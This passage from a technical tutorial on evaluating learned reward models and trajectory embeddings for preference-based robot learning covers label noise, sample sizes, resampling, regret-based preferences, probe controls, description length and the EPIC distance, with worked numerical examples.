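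Chi and colleagues split their comparisons by time. They trained a reward model on the 20,160 earlier comparisons and tested it on the 6,858 later ones, whose websites came from newer and more advanced AI output. This resembles actual use, where a reward model has to score behaviour that did not exist when its training data was collected. The model reached 70.2% accuracy when it had recordings of an AI agent using the websites, and 68.2% when it had only the code.

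### Test pairs from a different source

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how far accuracy on one source of comparisons carries over to another. They used six datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in their prompts, answer style and labelling instructions. They trained each reward model on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset's held-out pairs and on the other two datasets about the same quality.

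In each case, a small language model learned from the original labels and then labelled further pairs to train a larger one. The table gives the larger model's accuracy minus the smaller model's, in percentage points, for three selected cases. In the SEAM labelling method, the larger model writes reasons and the smaller one picks the label. "Anchored" training keeps the larger model's internal representations close to those it had before.

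| Training dataset and method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless, standard | +1.48 | RAIL +0.52 |
| HelpSteer3, anchored | +0.33 | UltraFeedback +4.69, Anthropic Helpful −2.61 |
| HelpSteer3, SEAM | −15.67 | UltraFeedback +6.25, Anthropic Helpful +9.95 |

In the most striking case, SEAM, an evaluator with only held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would have rejected the larger model, although it clearly beat the smaller one on both other datasets. The smallest differences are averages over three training runs and may well be noise. The data are also chatbot answers with partly machine-made labels, so the size of these effects could be quite different for robot trajectories.

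Training a policy on a reward changes the source of the trajectories further, because the policy keeps producing new behaviour. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a check of 25,600 answers that a small language model gave during training against an answer key the reward had never had access to. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 steps, so the model did not find answers that the reward systematically overrated. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one small model and requires training a policy.

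### Wrong labels

People click the wrong button, lose concentration and misunderstand instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also names expertise, culture and interface design as reasons why judgements vary. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and a is the reward's true accuracy, the reward agrees with a label in two cases: both are right, or both are wrong. The observed accuracy is therefore

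$$a_{\text{obs}}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If the true accuracy is $a=0.95$ and 10% of labels are flipped ($e=0.1$), the observed accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A perfect reward function would score 0.90 on these labels, so 0.86 is only 0.04 below the maximum. Solving for $a$ gives the correction $a=(a_{\text{obs}}-e)/(1-2e)$, which converts 0.86 back to 0.95.

To estimate e, the evaluator can have two people label the same pairs. If they make errors independently at rate e, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, which is 0.82 for e = 0.1. This works only if each pair has a correct label. When 70% of users want the robot to be quick and 30% want it to be gentle, no single reward can match more than 70% of their labels on pairs that force a choice between the two, even if nobody makes a mistake.

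The formula also assumes that labeling errors are spread evenly over the pairs. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the reward is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with no wrong labels and a perfect score for the reward, and the other half have 20% wrong labels and a true accuracy of 0.9. The average label error rate is again 10% and the average true accuracy is again 0.95, but the observed accuracy is 0.87, which the formula corrects to 0.96.

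Errors that the reward has learned from its labellers are more serious. If the people who label both the training and the test pairs always mistake a slow trajectory for a careful one, a reward can reproduce this mistake and score 100%, and more labels from the same people would not reveal it.

### How many pairs

The standard error of an accuracy is the typical distance between the measured value and the value that an unlimited number of similar pairs would give. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs it is

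$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 70% accuracy measured on 30 test pairs is √(0.21/30) = 0.084, or about 8 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, from 54% to 86%. Each split in Bobu and colleagues' user study had only 30 test pairs. Averaging over many splits helps, but the splits all reuse the same 100 answers. Even 100 independent answers would leave a standard error of 4.6 points for one participant.

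Comparing two reward models takes far more pairs. If each model has its own test set, the number of pairs per model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 pairs per model. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the observed accuracies become 74% and 78%, and the number rises to about 1,800. Including easy pairs increases the number even more. In the earlier example with rewards X and Y, it rises from about 80 hard pairs to about 620 mixed ones.

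Testing both models on the same pairs requires fewer labels, because one set of labels serves both models and pairs that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise to the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for language models because different models tend to do badly on the same questions. Suppose that both reward models are right on 75% of the pairs, only the better one on 10%, only the weaker one on 5%, and neither on the remaining 10%. The accuracies are again 85% and 80%, but the sum in square brackets is replaced by 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475. About 460 pairs are then enough, compared with a total of 1,800 for two separate test sets.

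An evaluator who compares many candidates needs a stricter significance threshold. Ten equally good rewards allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about two of those comparisons will show a difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates sample sizes and corrects for the number of comparisons.

### When pairs are not independent

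All of these formulas count pairs as if each brought new information. The 433 test pairs in *Event2Reward* come from only 139 trajectories, 46 successes and 93 failures, so one unusual success can affect many pairs at once. To allow for this, the evaluation resampled trajectories instead of pairs:

1. Within each task, draw as many successful trajectories as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the failures.
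2. Count each pair as many times as the product of its two trajectories' counts.
3. Recalculate the accuracy.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Accuracy averaged 95.0% over ten tasks, with an interval from 89.9% to 99.0%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval of roughly 92% to 98%. One task had only two successes and five failures, which make ten pairs. Its accuracy was 70%, with an interval from 20% to 100%.

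Resampling cannot measure uncertainty when the sample contains no errors. One task had eight pairs, all ranked correctly, so its interval ran from 100% to 100%. Even if the eight pairs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. The intervals also cover only one trained reward model, so they leave out variation between training runs.

Labels from the same person are also related, since people differ in how they weigh speed, safety and neatness. With m labels per person and a correlation ρ between one person's results, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten people with 30 pairs each and a correlation of 0.1 give a factor of 3.9, so an estimate from their 300 labels is about as precise as one from 77 independent labels. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions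 per passage. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

The evaluator should resample trajectories for a claim about new trajectories judged by the same people, and resample people for a claim about new users. In the second case, adding people reduces the uncertainty more than adding labels from each person. With fewer than about ten people, even the interval from resampling people is likely to be too narrow.

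### What a preference label measures

The accuracy formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. Knox and colleagues doubted this, and proposed that people prefer the clip with the better decisions. They measure decisions by *regret*, the return that a clip gives away compared with acting optimally. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip τ is

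$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_0)-\left[G(\tau)+V^*(s_T)\right]$$

where G is the summed reward, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that an agent can still collect from state s. Suppose two delivery vans start five steps from their goal and lose 1 per step. One takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away.

| Clip | Summed reward | Best return from start | Best return from end | Regret |
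|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The two clips have the same summed reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Replacing summed reward with negative regret raises the first clip's chance to 98%, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

Knox and colleagues tested the two rules on 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The participants first learned the rewards in a grid world where a van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to the choice a person made was about 57% under regret, 54% under summed reward and 50% under guessing. Regret describes the preferences better, but neither rule predicts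 individual choices well. The task was designed to make the best route hard to work out, which may have made the regret rule fit less well than it would elsewhere.

Even a perfect reward can get a poor accuracy score if people's labels disagree with the preferences it implies. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's labels agreed with the true reward under two rules, summed reward and regret, and tried to raise the agreement. In the mildest version, they changed only the question, which was originally "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret. In other versions, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, or taught people to calculate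 it.

| Change | Agreement with summed reward, before and after | Agreement with regret, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| different question | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |
| training | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| training, then a new task | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| values on display | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |

"Before" refers to a separate control group. With the ordinary question, the true reward's accuracy was only 54.8% when scored by summed reward, barely better than guessing, but 69.9% on the same labels when scored by regret. The new question raised the summed-reward accuracy by about 10 points (p = 0.016). Each group had only nine people, and the significance test treated their labels as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The much larger effects of training and displayed values support the general point that accuracy can change while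 the reward stays the same.

A low accuracy on short clips can therefore mean that the reward is wrong or that people judged by a different rule. The wrong candidate can even score higher. Negative regret equals $G(\tau)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$, which is the return under the true reward after potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. If people judge by regret, this shaped reward will predict their choices better than the true reward, although both have the same optimal policies.

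Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better learned reward either. People trained to judge by summed reward agreed with that rule 75.5% of the time, yet rewards learned from their labels led to near-optimal policies less often than rewards learned from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because preferences based on summed reward may not identify the true reward. For example, they may not reveal a constant added to every step.

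In a simulator, the evaluator can check for a mismatch by scoring the true reward on the same labels under both rules before scoring any learned reward. With real users, it is safer to compare complete trajectories that start in the same state. Shaping doesn't change these comparisons, so the two rules agree as long as actions have predictable results, as Knox and colleagues show. But people then have to watch whole trajectories instead of clips of a few seconds.

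## How network size, freezing and training settings change the score

Transfer preference accuracy (TPA), which Bobu and colleagues call test preference accuracy, is meant to score an embedding, but the score also depends on the size and training settings of the preference network. A large network can make up for a poor embedding by learning what a better one would have supplied, while a small network can make a good embedding score poorly because it cannot use information in the form the embedding stores it. Changing only the preference network can therefore change an embedding's score and reverse the ranking of two embeddings.

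### Missing information and information that is hard to use

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the loss of a reward model into a part that depends only on the embedding and a part that depends on the reward built on it. Let p be the true probability that people prefer A to B, and let $p_\phi$ be the average of this probability over all pairs with the same two embedding vectors as A and B. The loss above the lowest possible loss is then

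$$L(r)-L^{*}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D(p_\phi\,\|\,\hat p)\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the reward model predicts with the Bradley-Terry formula, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose people prefer a trajectory that avoids the laptop 80% of the time, but the embedding gives it the same vector as the trajectory that crosses the laptop. Any preference network must then predict 50%. The embedding loss for this pair is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, and a wider preference network or more training cannot reduce it. The agreement cost covers the remaining error, which can come from a network that is too small, too few labels, or combined preferences that form a cycle, so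 that no single reward fits them.

The embedding loss alone is a poor way to compare embeddings because it is zero whenever every trajectory gets its own vector, which is usually the case even with a random network. Most of the difference between a trained and a random embedding is therefore in the agreement cost, which depends on how easily a given network can extract the reward from a given number of labels. A TPA score can't be interpreted without knowing the network and the number of labels used.

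### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models have faced the same problem with probes, which are small networks that predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's frozen internal vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors lose no information, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

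Their remedy is a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task is the probe's *selectivity*. These are their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
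|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| the same with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the 1,000-unit probe could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Using fewer units, fewer training examples or a penalty on large weights helped reduce memorisation, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

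Probe size also affected the comparison of embeddings. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored slightly higher than an untrained version of the network, at 96.6% against 96.3%. With the 1,000-unit probe, the untrained version scored higher, at 97.1% against 97.0%. Differences this small may be noise, but they show how a large probe can erase the advantage of a trained embedding. On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. A network with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, so the simpler probe left some information unused.

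*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. The obvious control for measuring selectivity on preferences is to give every trajectory a random reward and label pairs accordingly, but this works only if trajectories from the training pairs reappear in the test pairs, as words do in text. In a grid with 490 trajectories, 190 random training pairs would include about 54% of the trajectories, and about 29% of random test pairs would consist of two trajectories seen in training. If the evaluator splits the data by trajectory, no network, however large, can be expected to beat 50% on the control.

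Shuffling labels within groups works better in that case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying one of a language model's internal states into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, on average by 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With robot trajectories from several kitchens, an evaluator could shuffle the rewards within each kitchen. If a preference network still scored well above 50% after this shuffle, it would be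 recognising kitchens.

Selectivity does not fully separate the embedding's effect on the score from the network's. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a random language model. Control accuracy thus depends on the embedding too, so subtracting it can lower the score of an embedding that makes individual items easy to recognise.

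Feature prediction error (FPE) can have a control as well. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target numbers ten times, averages the resulting errors and calculates

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}$$

If the FPE is 0.035 and the shuffled error is 0.083, the result is 0.58, so the embedding removes 58% of the error. This is easier to interpret than 0.035 alone.

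### Description length

Two embeddings can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far fewer labels or a much simpler network. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embedding vectors. Vectors that predict the labels better require fewer bits.

In the version that is easiest to use, the online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any prediction, which costs one bit per preference label. Both sides then train the same network on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If $B_i$ is the block that follows the first $t_i$ labels, and $\theta_i$ are the network weights trained on those $t_i$ labels, the total length is

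$$L=t_1-\sum_{i}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(B_i)$$

In this invented example, embeddings A and B perform equally well on the last block:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | A, bits | B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
| 11 to 20 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 21 to 40 | 20 | 9 | 14 |
| 41 to 80 | 40 | 16 | 18 |
| 81 to 160 | 80 | 28 | 28 |
| total | | 69 | 79 |

Accuracy measured only after 80 labels could be the same for both, but A's message is 10 bits shorter because its network learned sooner. A TPA curve over several values of M contains much of the same information, so an evaluator who has already trained the networks for that curve can calculate a description length with little extra computation.

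Voita and Titov found description length much more stable than accuracy. For ELMo's lowest layer, they compared the real part-of-speech task with the control task under ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the control task above the real one in eight settings, while description length ranked the real task first in all ten. The order of the upper two layers also changed with the random seed under accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% against 97.48% with another), but not under description length.

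The measure can rank representations differently depending on which code is used. Voita and Titov report that the online code agrees with a variational code, which counts the bits for the network's weights directly, but their table has an exception. On a yes-or-no task about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code needed 55 kilobits for ELMo's second layer and 65 for a random one, while the variational code needed 56.8 and 54.3, which reverses the order. Their part-of-speech data also had 950,000 training labels, so even their first block was about five times as large as the 190 labels at the end of a TPA curve. With only 190 labels, the result may depend heavily on which ones come first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages the online code over ten random orders of the data, and evaluators working with preferences should,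 it seems, do at least that.

### Published settings

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, used TPA to test CLEA, a method that trains an embedding on which robot behaviours people tried out and which they ignored. Their preference networks differ from those of Bobu and colleagues in almost every setting:

| Setting | SIRL, grid | SIRL, arm | CLEA |
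|---|---|---|---|
| hidden layers | 2 of 128 units | 2 of 1,024 units | 2 of 256 units |
| weights in the network (calculated) | about 17,500 | over 1 million | about 99,000 |
| epochs | 500 | 1,000 | 60 |
| batch size | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| L2 weight | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| highest predicted probability (calculated) | 51% | 60% | 97% |

An epoch is one pass through the training pairs, so the amount of training a network gets depends on the number of pairs as well as the number of epochs. In the grid, ten labels fit into one batch, which gives one update per epoch and 500 in total. With 190 labels, there are three batches per epoch and 1,500 updates in total. Networks at the right end of a TPA curve have therefore had both more labels and more training. CLEA's networks had about 70 training pairs per person, which gives only 300 updates.

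The L2 weight is easy to misread. It usually refers to a penalty on the weights of a network, but here it applies to the squared rewards that the network predicts. If the penalty for each pair is the L2 weight λ times the sum of the two squared rewards, the best reward gap d for a pair that people always answer the same way minimises

$$\ln(1+e^{-d})+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$$

The result is d = 0.05 for λ = 10, d = 0.40 for λ = 1 and d = 3.4 for λ = 0.01, which correspond to the probabilities in the last row of the table. A network in the grid could order every pair correctly and still never assign the correct order a probability above about 51%. Its accuracy would be perfect because accuracy counts only the order, but encoding each label at 51% would take 0.97 bits, barely less than the 1 bit needed without a prediction. To use description length, an evaluator would first have to weaken the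 penalty or rescale the rewards using separate pairs.

### What is known about width

The SIRL results don't isolate the effect of network width, because Bobu and colleagues changed width and environment together. Compared with the grid experiments, the arm experiments also used twice as many epochs, a tenth of the L2 weight, different features and an input about a hundred times as large. If an embedding does better in the grid than with the arm, any of these differences could be the reason.

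No published study appears to vary only the width of the preference network on a fixed embedding and report TPA. The closest is *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* by Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025). They trained reward networks with 4 to 4,096 units per layer and 3 to 13 layers on 16,384 simulated comparisons, repeating each combination of width and depth 50 times. The inputs were raw states of ten numbers, with no embedding, and the agent chose between two actions. As the networks grew, regret (the true reward lost by choosing the action with the higher learned reward) fell, stayed near its minimum over a broad range of sizes, then rose.

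This suggests that the exact width rarely matters unless it is extreme. But 16,384 comparisons are 86 times as many as the largest M in the SIRL experiments. In the theory of Luo and colleagues, the bound on the error from limited data grows with network size and shrinks with the number of comparisons. With ten labels, excess width could therefore start to do harm at a much smaller width.

The benefit of a larger network also depends on its input features. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) combines frozen features from several expert networks for a classification task. Replacing a linear combiner of 10,000 weights with a network of 3.5 million weights raised the score by 0.004 with one set of experts on the standard test. On a harder test, the change was −0.002 for the same set but +0.014, +0.031 and +0.046 for three others. An evaluator who compared these four sets using only one network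 size could not separate the quality of the features from how well they suit that size.

Dennler and colleagues provide a hint that the same happens with preferences. They evaluated their embeddings with the 256-unit network and also with a linear reward. CLEA+AE and CLEA+VAE are versions that also learn to compress and rebuild the behaviours, using an ordinary and a variational autoencoder. With 128 numbers per behaviour, their scores were:

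| Behaviour | Reward model and measure | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sounds | network, accuracy | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| sounds | linear, alignment | 0.140 | 0.175 |
| head movements | network, accuracy | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| head movements | linear, alignment | 0.147 | 0.377 |

CLEA+AE does better with the network, and CLEA+VAE does better with the linear reward. However, the network was scored by accuracy and the linear reward by alignment. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the embedding of the person's favourite behaviour, averaged over the course of learning. The reversal could therefore come from the change of measure, and checking this would require the linear reward's accuracy.

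Even a linear reward can generally fit whatever rankings a person gives when it has 128 weights and about 70 training pairs. On SIRL's six-number embedding in the grid, it would have only six weights. Using a linear reward to compare embeddings of different lengths therefore gives the longer one more capacity. In Dennler and colleagues' experiments, the best of seven video embeddings also changed with length: CLEA+AE for 8 numbers, a plain VAE for 16 and CLEA+VAE for 32.

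### Frozen and unfrozen embeddings

If an embedding is unfrozen, training on the preference labels updates both the embedding and the preference network. For the arm, this adds more than three million trainable weights to the million in the preference network, all trained on at most 190 labels.

Bobu and colleagues tested each embedding frozen and unfrozen, and with and without VAE pretraining. SIRL scored higher when frozen, and every other embedding scored higher when unfrozen. The embeddings trained on preferences did better without VAE pretraining. Their main figure shows each method at its best setting.

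That is a reasonable way to find which method gives the most accurate rewards for someone who will tune it anyway. In one respect it also favors the other methods over SIRL, because they did worse when their embeddings were frozen. SIRL's lead at 1,000 queries should therefore be even larger if every embedding were frozen.

The main figure compares frozen SIRL with unfrozen rivals, so it doesn't show whether SIRL is the best starting point for further training. SIRL did worse unfrozen, so its lead would be smaller if all the embeddings were unfrozen, and could disappear. The figure also doesn't show how much useful information the rival embeddings contained at the start, because training on the preference labels had changed them by the time of the test. FPE is better evidence of that, because Bobu and colleagues froze every embedding for it.

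The result probably also depends on the number of labeled comparisons. Freezing keeps a few dozen comparisons from distorting a good embedding. With many thousands, training the embedding could fill its gaps, and freezing it might then give worse results.

### The bias from picking the best setting

Reporting each method at its best setting also inflates the scores if that setting was chosen using the same test data. Bobu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of preferences for choosing settings, so their scores may be too high.

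Suppose an embedding has a true accuracy of 80% under all of its settings, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, which is what about 180 independent test pairs would give. Four settings might score 77%, 79%, 81% and 84%, and the evaluator reports 84%. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected excess of the highest score is:

| Settings tried | Excess in standard errors | Excess with a standard error of 3 points |
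|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |

The highest-scoring of four equally good settings therefore looks about 3 points better than it is. This bias largely cancels when comparing methods with the same number of settings and similar noise, but not when the numbers differ. Freezing and VAE training give four combinations for an embedding trained on preferences but only two for a random one, since a random embedding with VAE training is the VAE. In this example, the embedding with four settings would appear 1.4 points better than the random one even if the two were equally good.

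An excess of three points is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. Settings tested on the same pairs share part of their error, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the excess from 3.1 to 2.2 points. The excess almost vanishes if one setting is clearly better than the rest, because the evaluator would have picked it anyway.

Tuning on separate data removes the bias. Dennler and colleagues chose their embedding settings using answers from the people who had customised the robot, then measured TPA on a different group. The tuning data for the preference network should also come from other people or other rewards, because a new user who has given only ten labels has none to spare for choosing the network's width.

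### A sensitivity check

The following check shows whether a comparison of embeddings depends on the preference network. The particular numbers are suggestions.

1. Divide the preferences, not just the pairs, into a tuning set of 10 rewards and a test set of 20.
2. Freeze every embedding, including a random one, and rescale its numbers to the same spread, so that a penalty or learning rate has a similar effect on all of them.
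3. Choose three preference networks: a linear one, one with two layers of 128 units and one with two layers of 1,024. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses a linear one on frozen language-model vectors.
4. For each embedding and network, pick the learning rate, the number of updates and the penalties on the tuning rewards, from the same list of options for every embedding.
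5. Train on the test rewards with M = 10, 30, 100 and 190 labels and five random seeds, using the same pairs for every embedding.
6. Report the order of the embeddings for each network and each M, together with the variation between seeds and between rewards.
7. Repeat the comparison with all embeddings unfrozen, and report it separately.

For each frozen embedding, step 5 requires 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 1,200 small networks. At two seconds each, five embeddings would take a little over three hours.

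These invented results are for M = 100:

| Preference network | Embedding A | Embedding B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 84% | 72% | 61% |
| 128 units | 85% | 81% | 68% |
| 1,024 units | 84% | 85% | 70% |

Embeddings A and B both contain the information that the test preferences depend on, but A has it in a form that a linear reward can use. An evaluator who saw only the last row would conclude that the two are equally good, while one who saw only the first row would conclude that B had lost most of the information. If the scores vary by two points between seeds, B's one-point lead in the last row is too small to show that the order has changed. If B led by a clear margin there, neither embedding would be better in general, and the evaluator should choose the one that scores higher with the network and number of labels that the robot will have.

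## Comparing a learned reward with a known one

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the ground-truth reward and can compare a learned reward with it directly, without collecting preference labels. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes such comparisons as particularly suitable for offline evaluation, when the data already contain ground-truth rewards and the experimenter wants to avoid training a policy. It is hard to choose a distance that ignores reward differences with no effect on behaviour but still detects those that affect it.

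### The cosine between two sets of weights

The easiest rewards to compare are linear ones that use the same features. Each is then just a list of weights, and the cosine similarity of two lists w and v is

$$\cos(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the two rewards' weight vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying all the weights of one reward by 10 leaves the similarity unchanged.

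A high cosine doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose the reward has two features, how upright the robot holds the cup and its distance from the laptop in decimetres. The true weights are (1, 0.1) and the learned weights are (1, −0.1), so the learned reward has the wrong sign for the laptop. The cosine is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98. Now the robot has to choose between two routes, and it can hold the cup equally upright (0.9) on both:

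| Route | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 decimetres from the laptop | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 decimetres from the laptop | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The learned reward sends the robot past the laptop. The two rewards match on uprightness, but uprightness doesn't affect this choice. Conversely, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but lead to the same choice whenever one route is best on both features.

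The cosine also depends on the units. With the distance in metres, the same two rewards have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.

Correlating the rewards over actual trajectories solves the problem with units and takes account of what the robot can do. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features over those trajectories, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}$$

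This is guaranteed to equal the cosine only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Over the two routes in the table, it is −1.

### Weight alignment in the CLEA experiments

The alignment scores of Dennler and colleagues are cosines of this kind. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the embedding of the person's favourite behaviour, w*, takes their place. After each comparison, they drew M sets of weights that were plausible given the answers so far, and calculated

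$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{w^{*}\cdot w_m}{\|w^{*}\|\,\|w_m\|}$$

The reported score is the average alignment over 100 comparisons. It includes the first few, when the weights are still mostly guesses, so it can be well below the final alignment.

They tested seven embeddings at five lengths, from 8 to 128 numbers, on videos, sounds and head movements. CLEA+VAE had the highest alignment in 10 of these 15 tests and CLEA+AE in only two. Averaging their results over the five lengths gives:

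| Behaviour | CLEA | CLEA+AE | CLEA+VAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| videos | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| sounds | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| head movements | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Preference accuracy instead favours CLEA+AE for both videos and sounds. The disagreement with alignment is clearest for sounds, where CLEA+AE's alignment is less than half that of CLEA+VAE.

The accuracy is probably the better guide, because the favourite's embedding can be a poor substitute for the true weights.

 

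Suppose someone ranks behaviour A above B and B above C, and the embeddings of A, B and C are (2, 2), (1.5, −1) and (1, 0). The weights (1, 0) give rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1, which match the ranking, even though the alignment of these weights with A is only 0.71. The weights (2, 2) have an alignment of 1 with A, the maximum, but they give rewards of 8, 1 and 2, which puts C above B.

### EPIC

The weights of two neural networks can't be compared in this way, so a distance between them has to use the rewards they output. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from Gleave and colleagues, correlates these outputs over many transitions, a transition being a state, an action and the next state. Before that, it removes potential-based shaping, which can change every reward without changing the best policy. The procedure has four steps:

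1. Choose a coverage distribution, meaning the transitions on which to compare the rewards. They can come from a policy that acts at random, for example.
2. Convert both rewards to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen transitions.
4. Convert the correlation to a distance, $D=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

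The canonical form of a reward R is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-m(s)+\gamma\,m(s')-\gamma\,\bar m$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state x, with a random action and an independently chosen random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of m over all states. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward of every transition out of s by 1. It lowers their average by 1 as well, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The same happens with s'.

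In this example, a cup is either on the counter or on the table, and the reward is 1 for moving it from the counter to the table. The discount is 0.9, all four transitions are equally likely, and the action makes no difference. The shaped reward uses a potential of 0 for the counter and 10 for the table.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| counter to counter | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
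| counter to table | 1 | 10 | 0.275 |
| table to counter | 0 | −10 | 0.225 |
| table to table | 0 | −1 | −0.225 |

The original reward averages 0.5 over transitions that start at the counter, 0 over those that start at the table, and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for moving the cup to the table is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. For the shaped reward, the same calculation is 10 − 0.9 × 5.5 − 5 + 0.9 × 0.25, which is also 0.275. The two rewards are equivalent, and the distance between their canonical forms is 0. Without the canonical form, their correlation would be 0.84 and their distance 0.29.

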